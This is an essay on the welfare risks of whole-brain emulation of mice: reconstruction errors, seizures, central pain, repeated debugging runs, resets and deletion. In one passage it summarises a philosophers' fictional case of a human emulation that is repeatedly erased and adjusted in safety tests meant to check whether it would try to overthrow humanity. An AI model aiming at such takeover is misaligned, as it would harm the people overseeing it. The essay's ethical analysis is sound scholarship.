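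AI models can now make many of the proofreaders' decisions too. In *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) trained a model on expert decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue. It matched human accuracy at correcting splits and identifying merges. Li's team adapted general-purpose vision-language models to the same data. The best scored 95% on splits and 91% on merges, where each score is the average of its accuracy on real errors and on correct tracings. Accuracy falls in unfamiliar tissue. When the team adapted the models to mouse and fly tissue alone, the best score on merges was 85% in mouse tissue but 77% in human tissue. Models could have the same problem with the first macaque connectome, because they would have few corrected examples to learn from. E11 Bio (2025), a research organisation that develops brain-mapping tools, is trying to make tracing itself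 easier by giving each neuron a molecular barcode. It has piloted the method in mouse hippocampus.

Careful proofreading works. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that an annotator spent 18 hours looking for remaining mistakes in 12 proofread cells. About 99% of the synapses listed as inputs belonged to the cells, and tracing errors had removed only about 1% of the true inputs. In a separate sample of dendrites, however, the reconstruction had missed 12% of the spines, the tiny bumps where a cortical cell receives most of its excitation. Engineers in a hurry to run the first emulated mouse would probably do less proofreading than these cells received.

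### What a perfect map would still leave out

A synapse's effect depends on its strength and on whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. In mouse cortex, a neuron's shape usually shows which of the two its synapses do. But Bae's team followed one fully proofread neuron to its 1,412 output synapses and found that 359 ended on fragments of unidentified cells and another 116 on cells that the software could not classify reliably. A modeller would therefore not know whether about a third of this neuron's output synapses reached excitatory or inhibitory cells. This matters because exciting an inhibitory cell quiets its neighbours.

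In 2024, Nils Eckstein and colleagues built a program that identifies a fly neuron's transmitter from electron microscope images. It was correct for 87% of synapses and 94% of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model of the fly's visual system whose ability to detect motion depended heavily on connections being correctly labelled as excitatory or inhibitory. They also describe the whole-brain model that Eon later gave a body, which has cruder settings. It treats neurons that release dopamine or serotonin as simply excitatory, and its neurons are silent without input. Its predictions still matched 91% of 164 experimental results, mostly on feeding and grooming. So a model can get a lot of behaviour right with crude settings, but this doesn't show whether an emulated mouse with equally crude settings would be comfortable.

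Recordings from the living brain help estimate the strengths of connections between neurons, but often can't determine them exactly. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit that drives a crustacean's stomach, and found that very different strengths could produce almost identical rhythms. An emulated mouse could likewise match every recording made while the original mouse was calm and still have the wrong strengths, and the error might appear only when something frightened the emulation.

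Leaving out neuromodulators would cause faults even if every connection were right. Pathways from the brainstem use noradrenaline and serotonin to weaken pain signals in the spinal cord, and drugs that boost both relieve some kinds of nerve pain. An emulation with pain pathways but without these chemicals would lack this defence. Mice engineered to make no dopamine barely move, stop eating and starve within weeks of birth. An emulation without neuromodulators might therefore be both listless and in more pain than it should be, and its listlessness would make the pain harder to notice.

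The computer can also introduce faults. A simulation advances in small time steps, and Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, warn that steps that are too long can make simulated neurons fire together when the real ones would not. Halving the step typically doubles the computation, so developers will always be tempted to use longer steps.

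### How a small error can become a large one

Most networks of neurons excite and inhibit themselves. Let r be a network's average firing rate, I its input from outside, and wE and wI the strengths of its internal excitation and inhibition. Then

r = I + wE × r − wI × r, which gives r = I/(1 − wE + wI).

The network is stable only if wE − wI is below 1. Above that, any increase in activity causes a larger one, and the firing rate keeps climbing. If wE is 5 and wI is 4.5, the two nearly cancel, and the network fires at twice its input. The table shows the effect of losing some of this network's synapses.

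| Synapses lost | wE | wI | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4.5 | 2I |
| 10% of both kinds | 4.5 | 4.05 | 1.8I |
| 10% of excitation only | 4.5 | 4.5 | I |
| 5% of inhibition only | 5 | 4.275 | 3.6I |
| 10% of inhibition only | 5 | 4.05 | 20I |
| 15% of inhibition only | 5 | 3.825 | Runaway |

Losing a tenth of all synapses barely changes the network's activity, but losing a tenth of the inhibition alone makes it ten times as active. Mistaking inhibition for excitation is worse, because it lowers wI and raises wE at once. If modellers got the sign wrong for 5% of the inhibition, the rate would reach 20I, and at 6% it would grow without limit.

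The overall error rate matters less than whether errors affect excitatory and inhibitory synapses equally, and they probably don't. *Specific inhibition and disinhibition in the higher-order structure of a cortical connectome* notes that accuracy scores for inhibitory synapses, and for those on the shafts of dendrites, are 78% to 97% of the scores for excitatory synapses or those on spines. If the software finds 89% of the excitatory synapses, the overall rate in MICrONS, then at the top of that range it would find 86% of the inhibitory ones, and the network would fire at a nearly normal 2.3I. At the bottom it would find 69%, and the network's activity would run away. Missing spines would have the opposite effect, since spines carry mostly excitatory synapses. By the same paper's calculations, errors at MICrONS rates are far too small to explain the large-scale patterns it reports in the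 wiring, so a map can be accurate enough for studying anatomy but still too inaccurate to run as an emulation.

Living tissue can be about as sensitive as the model. In 1989 Yael Chagnac-Amitai and Barry Connors used a drug to weaken inhibition in slices of rat cortex, and a reduction of only 10 to 20% let synchronised activity spread across the tissue. Mice with one working copy of a gene called *Scn1a* instead of two have seizures and often die young, mainly because their inhibitory cells fire poorly. In 2020 Alessandro Sanzeni, Mark Histed and colleagues reported direct evidence that mouse cortex relies on inhibition to stay stable. When they stimulated inhibitory cells in several cortical areas, those cells ended up firing less. This happens in networks where excitation would grow uncontrollably without inhibition, because the excitatory cells quieten so much that they stop driving the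 inhibitory ones.

But the equation leaves out some limits on runaway activity. Real neurons can't fire faster than a few hundred times a second, and synapses weaken temporarily with repeated use, which can end a burst. The equation also gives every cell the same rate and ignores distance and delay, so it can't show whether a fault would spread through the whole network or stay local. The values 5 and 4.5 are illustrative, and a network further from the threshold for runaway activity would tolerate much larger losses.

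Engineers would also retune a model that fired too much, perhaps by strengthening the inhibitory synapses they had found until the average firing rate looked normal. This would prevent the simplest kind of runaway activity but would not restore the missing synapses. Some cells would get too much inhibition and others too little, so a small region could remain unstable even when the average rate was normal.

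### Seizures and awareness

Too little inhibition would most likely cause a seizure. In a generalised tonic-clonic seizure, abnormal activity involves both hemispheres, the body stiffens and jerks, and people usually lose awareness and remember nothing afterwards. Absence seizures, which mostly affect children, are lapses of awareness that typically last about ten seconds. An emulation would probably feel little or nothing during either kind of seizure, although a lack of memory does not prove that a person felt nothing.

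Many focal seizures, which begin in one part of the brain, leave the person aware, and what they feel depends on where the seizure is. A few patients feel bliss. Activity near the amygdala can bring sudden terror with no object, which roughly one in ten people with temporal lobe epilepsy report. Pain is rarer. Bryan Young and Warren Blume found in 1983 that 24 of 858 patients with epilepsy had painful seizures. In 2012 Laure Mazzola and colleagues reviewed 4,160 electrical stimulations of the cortex in 164 patients. Only about 1.4% caused pain, all in one small region around the rear of the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. Most stray activity in an emulated cortex would therefore probably not hurt, but a fault in a few cubic millimetres of that region could.

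Recent rat studies support the view that absence seizures interrupt experience in rodents too. In 2023, Cian McCafferty, Hal Blumenfeld and colleagues reported that awake rats from a strain prone to these seizures stopped responding during them. Neurons in the rats' cortex and thalamus fired rhythmically but less than usual overall. In 2024, Petteri Stenroos and colleagues scanned rats of the same strain while stimulating their eyes or whiskers. During seizures, the rats' brains responded much more weakly, and stimuli spread less far in the team's computer model of the brain.

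In 2017 Jeremy Taylor, Krista Rodgers and Daniel Barth rewarded rats for cutting short the spike-and-wave discharges that mark an absence seizure. The rats learned to do it, including some from a strain that researchers use to model human absence epilepsy. They probably could not have learned this if every discharge had made them completely unconscious. Some of these discharges may not be seizures at all, which makes it even riskier to treat the pattern as proof that an emulated rodent feels nothing.

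Sandberg told Ars Technica that a seizure might mean an emulation was not conscious, which is reasonable for generalised seizures but wrong for many focal ones. He is right to find an emulation with seizures worrying, because a model needs largely working neurons and strong connections to have a seizure. People with epilepsy are conscious for nearly all the time between seizures. If an emulated mouse had a one-minute seizure every ten minutes, the time between seizures might be more unpleasant than the seizures, since people often come out of a seizure confused, exhausted or frightened.

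An emulation might also stay aware during a seizure that would make a living mouse unconscious. Blumenfeld and his colleagues think that many temporal lobe seizures abolish awareness indirectly, by shutting down arousal systems deeper in the brain. The cortex then produces slow waves, although the seizure has not reached most of it. In 2009 Dario Englot and others in the group cut the fornix, a bundle of fibres leaving the hippocampus, in rats. Seizures in the hippocampus then no longer produced slow waves in the cortex or made the animals freeze. If an emulation's settings, rather than a working brainstem, kept its cortex awake, a seizure would have no arousal systems to shut down. If the seizure was near the amygdala, the emulation could remain aware of any fear it caused.

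### Pain that starts in the brain

In 1906 Joseph Jules Dejerine and Gustave Roussy described patients with severe pain on one side of the body after a stroke in the thalamus, which relays most sensation. Nothing was wrong with the limbs that hurt. This condition, now called central pain, often burns, and a cool breeze or the touch of a sleeve can be agonising. Gitte Andersen and colleagues followed about 200 stroke patients for a year in the 1990s, and 8% developed it. Researchers can produce something similar in rodents by causing a small bleed in the thalamus, after which the animals pull away from touches they used to ignore.

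The neuroanatomist A. D. Craig proposed that signals about cold normally suppress pain, so damage to the pathway that carries them causes pain. Healthy people can experience a mild version. In 1994 Craig and Catherine Bushnell had volunteers put a hand on alternating warm and cool bars. None of the bars was painful by itself, but together they produced a burning pain. If Craig is right, a few split errors in this pathway might put an emulated mouse in pain even if every signal from its virtual body were normal.

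This is less likely in an emulation with fixed synapses. Central pain often begins weeks or months after a stroke, which suggests that the damage alone is not enough and that slow changes in the surviving circuits also contribute. Such an emulation could not undergo those changes. But engineers could produce the same result by accident. If they found that the thalamus was too quiet because of a missing pathway and turned up its other inputs to compensate, one round of tuning could put the model in a state that an injured brain takes months to reach.

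Central pain would also be difficult to treat. Sandberg suggested to Ars Technica that emulations could have "virtual painkillers" better than real ones, since a programmer can leave out the signals that correspond to pain. This is easy when the signals come from a virtual paw, but when the pain arises inside the brain, someone first has to find which activity to remove. Neurologists often fail to relieve central pain even in patients who can describe exactly where it hurts.

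### Whether half-right is worse than badly wrong

A natural conclusion is that moderately inaccurate emulations pose the greatest welfare risk. A badly broken emulation can't feel anything, and a nearly correct one is much like an ordinary mouse, whose needs we understand. An emulation between the two may still be able to suffer but lack some of what normally limits suffering.

Several findings favour this view. Consciousness seems to require well-organised activity across large parts of the brain, and the clearest cases of its loss, such as generalised seizures and deep anaesthesia, disrupt that organisation. Pain seems to require much less organisation. Stroke patients can be in agony from the brain damage itself while awake and able to hold a conversation, and some focal seizures cause terror while the person remains aware. So a deteriorating brain could begin to suffer well before it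 loses consciousness. Linssen and Koene similarly suggest that cheap emulations of people might be prone to mental disorders or develop ones unknown in nature, though there is no evidence of such disorders yet.

A single scale from broken to correct is a poor guide to whether an emulation can suffer, because even a badly broken one might suffer unless the damage includes the parts that feeling depends on. More than half of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement, and some people born without a cerebellum are fully conscious. An emulation could therefore get all of those neurons wrong, fail most tests of accuracy, and still be just as able to suffer. The mice that the Stanford team bred to lack most of their cortex also moved about well, and on Merker's theory the core of consciousness would have survived in their brainstem.

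An emulation that is very close to a normal brain by any overall measure is no safer. A stroke that causes central pain can leave almost all of the brain intact, and a mouse with one faulty copy of *Scn1a* has nearly every synapse in the right place.

An emulation also does not stay at one point on the scale. Its activity may be normal for a minute, turn into a focal seizure that spreads to the whole brain, and then return to normal. Engineers also improve a model step by step, so a project that starts with a very poor copy and ends with an excellent one is likely to produce copies of intermediate quality along the way.

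A narrower version of the claim is more convincing, namely that the most dangerous faults spare the circuits for arousal, pain and fear but damage whatever restrains them. A model in which no neuron fires is about as safe as an emulation can be, but a low accuracy score alone is not a reason to think an emulation is safe.

### Testing how faithful a copy is

Linssen and Koene propose measuring fidelity by running the same tests on the emulation and the original. Some tests compare patterns of firing, including how often neurons fire, how spikes are spaced, how synchronously cells fire, and how the network responds to a stimulus. Others compare behaviour, and for people these include mazes, memory and planning tasks, and language tests. The emulation should match the original's scores, even low ones, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. Mazes and the firing tests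 would also work for mice, but questions about how the subject feels would not.

They also recommend running a model with different time steps and numerical precision, which is a good way to catch false synchrony. If neurons stop firing together when the time steps are shorter, the computer was causing the synchrony. They acknowledge that there is no agreed set of tests or passing score, and they regard even a comprehensive set as necessary but not sufficient. A further problem with animals is that modellers may have few recordings from, say, the mouse whose brain they scanned, and would have to compare the emulation with other mice.

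These tests measure resemblance, which is only loosely related to welfare. A mouse with central pain might run a maze normally and have ordinary firing rates in 99% of its brain, so it would pass if the engineers averaged its results. To assess welfare, they should report results for the pain, fear and arousal circuits separately, and treat a failure there as serious even if the other results are good. They should also test how the model responds to gentle disturbances, because different parameter settings can look identical at rest.

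For one such test, engineers could give a network a tiny pulse and measure how large the response is and how long it lasts, which would warn them of instability before a seizure began. In the rate model, a healthy network with wE = 5 and wI = 4.5 responds to one extra unit of input with two extra units of firing. After losing 10% of its inhibition, it responds with twenty, and in the simplest time-dependent version of the model, it also takes ten times as long to settle down. The test works best on a network steady enough to return to rest, and it could miss a small unstable patch if engineers measured only the average. They can try it first on isolated pieces of cortex or thalamus, where an overreaction is much less likely to hurt anything than in a complete, awake brain.

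## Restarts, copies and deletion during debugging

Engineers who find a fault in an emulated mouse will change the model and run it again, probably thousands of times. Between runs they can do things that are impossible with a living animal, such as restoring the mouse to its state an hour earlier. Whether this could harm the mouse is mostly a philosophical question, although studies of memory and stress in living animals help answer part of it.

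| Operation | What the engineers do | What it means for the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stop the program and keep its current state | It can continue where it left off |
| Reset | Load an earlier saved state | Its memories since the save disappear |
| Exact rerun | Start again from the same state with the same inputs and random numbers | The same events happen again in every detail |
| Changed rerun | Start again with a different parameter, input or set of random numbers | Different events follow from the same starting point |
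| Copy | Duplicate the saved state | Nothing, until someone runs the copy |
| Deletion | Erase every saved state | It can never run again |

A pause is harmless in itself. For the mouse, the first moment after the pause directly follows the last moment before it, even if the pause lasted a year. A copy that nobody runs has no experiences. Reruns, resets and deletion, however, could do harm.

Rerunning an emulation exactly takes extra work. Computers round off numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and thousands of processors working together may add in a different order each time unless engineers force them to keep the same one. Engineers may well do this when a fault has appeared only once and they want to see it again.

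### Why one emulation needs thousands of runs

The fullest description of this process is a fictional case in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, by the philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025). In 2080, a company that has already emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys is building Emma, its first human emulation. Emma combines the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, and many of her parameters start at the volunteers' average. At first her brain activity is too incoherent for her to have beliefs or desires, and it is unclear whether she is conscious. The engineers adjust her wiring and parameters by trial and error, as they did with the animal emulations.

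After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, Emma's mind resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic. She probably has sensations and emotions, but only in fragments. Coherent thought takes another million years or so. The company then tests whether she is safe. Whenever she makes an undesirable choice, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tests her again. This testing takes ten million years of her time, or just under two calendar years, and later tests on groups of copies take ten billion.

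Bradley and Saad invented Emma's numbers to make a moral point about AI, not to predict what will happen. But an emulated mouse would also go through a trial-and-error stage. It would start with many guessed parameters and, for the reasons given in the previous section, could pass through disordered states before it worked properly. A drug company would also want to begin every trial with the same rested mouse, just as Emma's company keeps returning her to a rested state in which she works well. The averaging would apply only in part, because a mouse emulation would have one animal's wiring, but modellers would fill the gaps with values from other mice.

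The millions of years probably would not apply to a mouse emulation, because a scanned mouse brain already contains an arrangement that worked, while Emma's builders have to make one working mind out of thousands that do not fit together. Most of the safety tests would also be unnecessary, because they check whether the mind would try to overthrow humanity, which is not a concern with a mouse.

Debugging a mouse emulation would still take a great many runs, partly because parameters interact. Trying every combination of five values for each of three parameters takes 125 runs, and for ten parameters it takes almost ten million. Search methods that skip most combinations still need many trials. Engineers also need to repeat runs because an emulation's activity depends on random noise and on the exact state of each neuron at the start, so a fault may appear in only some runs. If a fault appears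 in 5% of runs, engineers who try ten random starts have a 60% chance of missing it. With fifty starts, the chance falls to 8%.

Researchers who simulate brains today have no reason to limit how many interventions they try. Bradley and Saad cite a 2024 project in which Jung and colleagues used a supercomputer to simulate the brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease. Jung's team remarked in passing that virtual interventions, unlike those on patients, have no limitations. That attitude is natural towards a model that nobody thinks can feel, but it would be a bad one to take towards an emulated mouse, which might feel.

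### Adding up subject-time

Suppose a team tests 40 parameter settings from 50 random starts each, with each run lasting ten minutes of the mouse's time. The total subject-time is 40 × 50 × 10 = 20,000 minutes, or about 14 days. If 5% of the runs are distressing throughout, 100 versions of the mouse each spend ten minutes in distress, or about 17 hours in total. A project that needed a thousand such rounds would cause nearly two years of distress, about the lifespan of a laboratory mouse.

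If the 100 bad runs are scattered by chance across all 40 settings, the team cannot predict or avoid them. But they could instead all come from two settings that always cause distress. A team that tried each setting once first, and could recognise distress, would then drop those two after 20 minutes of distress instead of 17 hours. A team with a very large computer might miss this chance by starting all 2,000 runs at once, because every run would end before anyone looked at the results.

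In *The Interests of Digital Minds*, Bostrom (2018) suggests that something like the "three Rs" of animal research should guide work on some digital creatures. One of the three is reduction, which means getting comparable information from fewer animals. Counting animals would be misleading for emulations, because researchers can run one saved mouse 2,000 times. It would be better to reduce total subject-time across all runs, especially distressing time.

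Subject-time is less reliable for comparing species. A report from the research group Rethink Priorities gives about a 70% chance that species differ in their experience of time in morally relevant ways. A mouse may therefore have more or less experience in ten minutes than a monkey does.

### Fast and slow computers

Slow hardware does not shorten an emulation's suffering. At the speed of the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku, each ten-minute run would take more than five hours, and a single machine would need about 444 days for all 2,000. Bradley and Saad mention a model of the human cerebellum that ran 600 times slower than a real one. At that speed, ten minutes would take over four days. The mouse would live through 14 days in either case. The program still calculates every spike, and the mouse's sense of time slows down with the simulation because it depends on the same neurons. Slowness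 can mislead the people watching, however, because a thrashing animal would hardly seem to move.

Fast hardware has the opposite effect. Tomasik (2011), in *Sentience and clock speed*, quotes Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of an uploaded mind that runs a thousand times faster than the original brain, so the outside world seems to slow down by the same factor. A mouse emulation left running at that speed for eight hours overnight would live through about eleven months.

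Not everyone accepts that the animal's own time is the right measure. The philosopher Mogensen argues in *Welfare and Felt Duration* that a pain is worse the longer it lasts by the clock, regardless of how long it feels. He imagines that tiny probes record the brain activity of a woman called Simone throughout her life. After her death, people simulate that life at different speeds, so that it takes less than an hour on one computer and decades on another. Many people think all these lives are equally good for Simone, because each feels the same from the inside.

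Mogensen thinks the reasoning about Simone leads to a false conclusion in other cases. One mind with almost no memory might feel a constant pain for one second, and another might feel the same pain for two. If we match each moment t of the first pain with the moment 2t of the second, neither mind could notice a difference between matching moments. The reasoning would then imply that the pains are equally bad, but the longer one is surely worse. If Mogensen is right, slow hardware prolongs suffering, and the 17 hours of distress would become 22 days at Fugaku's speed.

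Mogensen's example is less similar to a slow computer than it seems. We naturally imagine that a two-second pain involves twice as much brain activity as a one-second pain, whereas a slowed emulation goes through exactly the same activity as a faster one. Pauses are also a problem for his view. If halving the speed doubles a pain, then pausing the computer for a weekend in the middle of a pain should make it last all weekend. Mogensen could reply that the mouse feels nothing during a pause. But on slow hardware, each simulated neuron spends most of its time waiting for its next update, which looks much like a long series of tiny pauses.

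Subject-time therefore seems the better measure, though this is not settled. Slow hardware does not reduce the mouse's suffering on either view, but fast hardware does on Mogensen's. A team relying on his view could run a mouse at a million times normal speed and treat its suffering as negligible. It would be safer to count whichever is longer, subject-time or clock time.

### Whether an exact rerun adds suffering

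If engineers run the same painful minute twice, with every spike in the same place, has the mouse suffered for two minutes or one? Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, discusses the same puzzle for two brains in identical conscious states. The view that they have two separate experiences he calls Duplication, and the view that they share a single one he calls Unification. He defends Duplication with several arguments:

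- Under Unification, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so the pain would give us no reason not to do it. It is hard to believe that torturing somebody becomes harmless because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists elsewhere.
- The universe may well be infinite. If so, chance has probably produced every possible human brain state somewhere, and under Unification nobody could ever cause any new pain.
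- In an infinite universe, some observers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang and get it wrong. We trust our own reading because correct readings are much more common. Under Unification each possible experience occurs only once, so correct readings would not be more common.
- Unification would make your experience now depend on brains in distant galaxies, or on brains that existed millions of years ago.

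The last argument applies directly to reruns. It would be very odd if an emulated mouse in pain felt nothing because the same computer had already gone through the same states. A defender of Unification could avoid the trouble with infinity by saying that only identical runs in the same laboratory share an experience. But they would have to explain why distance matters, and it is hard to think of a good reason.

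Bostrom could find only one explicit defender of Unification, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, both receiving the same signals. Surgeons swap one small piece at a time until all the tissue has changed ends. If you were one of the brains, you would now be at the other end, even though there was no moment when you crossed the table. Zuboff concludes that you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about personal identity, and that there are two streams of experience at every stage, whichever one we call yours.

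The physicist Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, makes a stronger case for discounting repeats. He imagines Alice, a terminally ill 21-year-old whose remaining life could continue in a computer. We could run that life N times, or the lives of N different people once each. The emulations are sealed off from the world, and every Alice receives the same list of random numbers, so her lives are identical. Kent sees no reason to care whether they run side by side or one after another. He finds it hard to give up the intuition that N Alices are worth less than N different people, which he calls replication inferiority. On a stronger version, replication futility, they are worth no more than one Alice.

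Someone who accepts futility can still agree that every Alice has her own experiences, but think that repeating them adds nothing of value. Kent also describes a more radical reason to accept futility, which is that if consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, the number of machines doing the processing should make no difference. Even that number is unclear, since we could regard each wire in a computer as two thinner wires side by side, and so count one computer as two.

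Bostrom had already proposed an answer to the puzzle about wires. Dividing a wire creates two computers once insulation separates the halves, since each could then respond differently. If the wire is divided only in imagination, there is still one computer, because if something blocked the upper half, the current would flow through the lower half instead. Similarly, a machine that guards against errors by doing everything twice contains one mouse if it duplicates each elementary step and immediately merges the results, but two if it completes separate runs and compares them at the end.

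The views give very different totals when engineers run one painful minute 1,000 times.

| View | Separate experiences | What the 1,000 runs count for |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | 1,000 | 1,000 minutes of pain, about 17 hours |
| Unification | 1 | 1 minute |
| Replication futility | 1 or 1,000 | 1 minute |
| Replication inferiority, if each repeat counts for 90% as much as the one before | 1,000 | 10 minutes |

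Kent was writing about good lives, and his reasons do not transfer well to pain. He thinks a universe with a billion identical Alices would be less interesting than one with a billion different people, but lack of variety is not why people object to pain. He also suggests it would be unfair to give Alice many lives when other people could have had one each. By the same standard, it would be unfair to make one mouse endure a thousand painful minutes.

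Futility also becomes less plausible when the runs are not quite identical. Kent argues that a few tiny glitches could not make a repeated life much more valuable, so anyone who accepts futility for identical lives must accept something close to it for very similar ones. He asks whether the life of one worker ant, cow or sheep is so different from another's. If the same principle held for suffering, a thousandth hen in a thousandth identical cage would hardly matter. People who care about hens will reject that conclusion, so they have a good reason to reject futility for pain.

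This dispute doesn't affect most debugging runs, because they differ from one another. In 2010 Michael London and colleagues estimated that a single extra spike in a rat's whisker cortex causes about 28 more in the cells it connects to. Two runs with different random starts would therefore soon have different spikes throughout the brain. None of the 2,000 runs in the example above is an exact rerun, so even under Unification the distress in each would count separately.

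Engineers can also avoid most exact reruns, including reruns of painful minutes, by recording the first run and studying the recording. In the online discussion *Consciousness of simulations and uploads*, one contributor contrasts two ways of repeating a brain's activity. The first is to reset the brain and give it the same input, which should produce the same experience again. The second is to build another brain whose neurons ignore their inputs and follow a log of the first run. By Bostrom's test, playing back the log would not be another run, because nothing in it could respond differently. If a mouse's 70 million neurons fire five times a second on average, a one-minute log contains 21 billion spikes, which would fit on a laptop.

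### Whether a reset or deletion harms an animal

Most philosophers who think death is bad for the one who dies explain the harm as deprivation of the good life that would have followed. On this account, deleting an emulation that can only suffer does it no harm. Deleting a comfortable one might do great harm, because an emulation does not have to age. Bradley and Saad point out that death could deprive a well-treated digital person of much more than it deprives us of. But the harm depends on the life the emulation would in fact have had, so if the team is going to close the project on Friday, deleting a contented mouse emulation on Thursday deprives it of only one day.

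Jeff McMahan, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks deprivation is only half of the explanation. If it were the whole explanation, the worst possible death would be that of a newly fertilised egg, which loses an entire life, and most people find this hard to believe. In *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death*, he defends a "time-relative interest account", in which the harm also depends on how closely the individual's mind when it dies is connected to the mind that would have enjoyed the lost good. Memories, plans and desires about the future all form such connections. Most animals live largely in the present, so they would be barely connected to their future and have only a weak interest in it.

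Present suffering gets no such discount. In one of McMahan's examples, an animal will soon die painlessly unless someone saves it. Saving it would cause a few days of moderate suffering, followed by five years of feeling neither good nor bad and then ten very happy years. McMahan's account can imply that letting the animal die is better. If that is right for an emulated mouse, the comfort promised for the finished version does little to justify making the present version suffer.

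Suppose the order is reversed, and saving the animal would give it a few pleasant days, then five neutral years, then weeks of intense suffering that nobody could prevent. The account now discounts the suffering because it is distant, so it can imply that we should save the animal, which McMahan himself finds very counterintuitive.

In *The Moral Significance of Animal Pain and Animal Death* (2011), Elizabeth Harman argues that McMahan's view is false. Her counterexample, which McMahan quotes, involves a horse named Tommy. Surgery now would cause Tommy two weeks of suffering and give him fifteen healthy years. Without it, he would have five good years and then several months of much worse suffering. Harman thinks McMahan's view forbids the surgery. McMahan answers that Tommy will still be alive in five years without the surgery, and his interests then count too. By the same reasoning, if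 a laboratory plans to keep running an emulated mouse with a fault that causes severe distress, the mouse's future interests count now and could justify a brief, unpleasant repair.

A simpler view is that only suffering matters morally in animals, so deleting an emulated mouse painlessly needs no justification. Many people who eat humanely reared meat seem to assume something like this. McMahan objects that if animals' happiness did not matter, there would always be a reason not to create an animal, because every animal risks suffering and no amount of pleasure could make up for it. An engineer who defends deletion this way therefore also faces a strong argument against creating the emulated mouse.

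A reset destroys much less than a deletion. Sandberg told Live Science that emulations can have "partial deaths that do not seem as bad", in which they are restored from a backup and lose the memories formed since it was made. Similarly, people sedated with midazolam may respond to questions and wince during a medical procedure yet remember none of it, and nobody thinks they have died. Resetting an emulation of a year-old mouse after a ten-minute run erases ten minutes from a life of about half a million.

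The badness of a reset is important to estimate correctly because there are so many resets. If each were as bad as an hour of distress, the 2,000 resets in the example would matter far more than the 17 hours of actual distress. The midazolam comparison suggests that a reset after a short run is much less bad than that. A reset would be a greater loss after a run of several months, in which the mouse had learned its way around and grown used to a companion.

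BioEdge raises the question of whether an emulated animal is really dead if identical copies of it still exist. If a disk holds two identical files of an emulated mouse, deleting one takes nothing from the mouse. But once engineers have run both for a while in different conditions, there are two mice with different memories, and deleting one ends a life that the other does not continue. Keeping a backup of every version would avoid this, but Bradley and Saad object that it replaces the problem of destroying minds with the problem of creating too many. Someone would have to decide when to save a version and what eventually to do with them all.

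### What erasing the memory does

Resetting an emulation to an earlier state erases its memory of distress, but the distress still happened on a particular computer at a particular time. Chomanski quotes the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who include the power to "change the past by going back to a save point" among a creator's godlike powers over a simulated being, but this power changes only the simulated world's past. Mogensen makes a related point with two imaginary people. One has been in pain for six minutes, and the other has been in pain for one minute but has false memories of five more. They feel the same now, but the first has clearly had the worse experience.

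Forgetting earlier runs spares an emulation from dread. A living mouse that has received one electric shock in a chamber will usually freeze when someone puts it back there the next day. Limits on how often laboratories may reuse an animal are partly meant to stop suffering from building up in this way. An emulation that starts from the same saved state every time enters the chamber without that fear, and its two-thousandth run is no more frightening than its first.

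But forgetting also prevents the animal from getting used to anything. Rats restrained every day usually release less stress hormone as the days go by. Suppose a mouse that remembered its earlier runs would find each one half as distressing as the one before. A thousand runs would then cause about twice as much distress as the first run alone. With a reset after each, they would cause a thousand times as much. Resets therefore reduce distress when the mouse is given electric shocks, which animals learn to fear, and increase it when the mouse faces something harmless but unfamiliar, such as a strange virtual body.

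Every run starts from the saved state, so if engineers saved the mouse during a seizure or a panic, each of the 2,000 runs would begin there. They could instead let one version settle down, save it when it is calm, and start the rest from that point. The later versions would benefit from the first one's adjustment, although the first would still have to go through it.

Most of this makes little difference in an emulation with fixed synapses, because it could not learn to dread the chamber or get used to it over days. Resetting the emulation would mainly clear short-lived effects, such as synaptic fatigue and leftover activity.

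### Repair, storage or deletion

A team will eventually have a damaged emulation it no longer needs. Sandberg told Live Science it was uncertain whether researchers could put damaged human emulations into storage while they tried to make a better version. Storage is easier to justify for a mouse, which feels nothing while stored and loses nothing as long as somebody eventually runs it again in good conditions. If nobody ever does, storage is no better for the mouse than deletion. A mouse brain has roughly 100 billion synapses, so at ten bytes each, the file would be about a terabyte and fit on one cheap drive.

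Repair is sometimes the kindest choice. Correcting a single wrong parameter that is causing the trouble is like giving a sick animal the right medicine. But if the engineers have to replace half of the wiring, they are closer to making a new mouse than to curing the old one, and the old one gains little. Each attempted repair also needs test runs, which may be distressing. A repair is worth attempting for the animal's sake only if the comfort it brings that animal is likely to outweigh the distress from the tests.

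If 100 versions of a mouse suffered and the healthy 101st lives in comfort, its comfort does not make up for their suffering. Bradley and Saad consider whether a company could compensate Emma with large amounts of pleasure, and object that a benefit in one life does not compensate for harm in another. Someone who steals from you cannot put it right by giving a generous present to a stranger. One could reply that the versions are hardly strangers because they share nearly all of their memories, but the first 100 did not experience what came later. On McMahan's account, even a single continuous mouse would be only weakly connected to its comfortable future.

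When an emulated mouse is in distress that nobody can relieve, the team should stop the run at once and usually delete the file. Vets routinely put down animals in that condition, and under Sandberg's own principle an emulated mouse should be treated the same way, so his worry about incurable emulation "patients" does not extend to mice. Keeping the file in the hope of a future cure has little value because a mouse has only a weak interest in a distant future, and anyone who obtained a copy could start the suffering again. The engineers can keep the logs, which contain most of what they need to learn from the failure.

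Deleting an emulated monkey would call for more hesitation than deleting an emulated mouse. Monkeys recognise their companions and remember what they have learned for a long time, so on McMahan's account they have a stronger interest in their own future than mice do. A laboratory that had stopped a damaged monkey emulation would have good reason to store it securely, even at some expense, rather than delete it, as long as there was a realistic prospect of repair.

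## Detecting and relieving distress in an emulated animal

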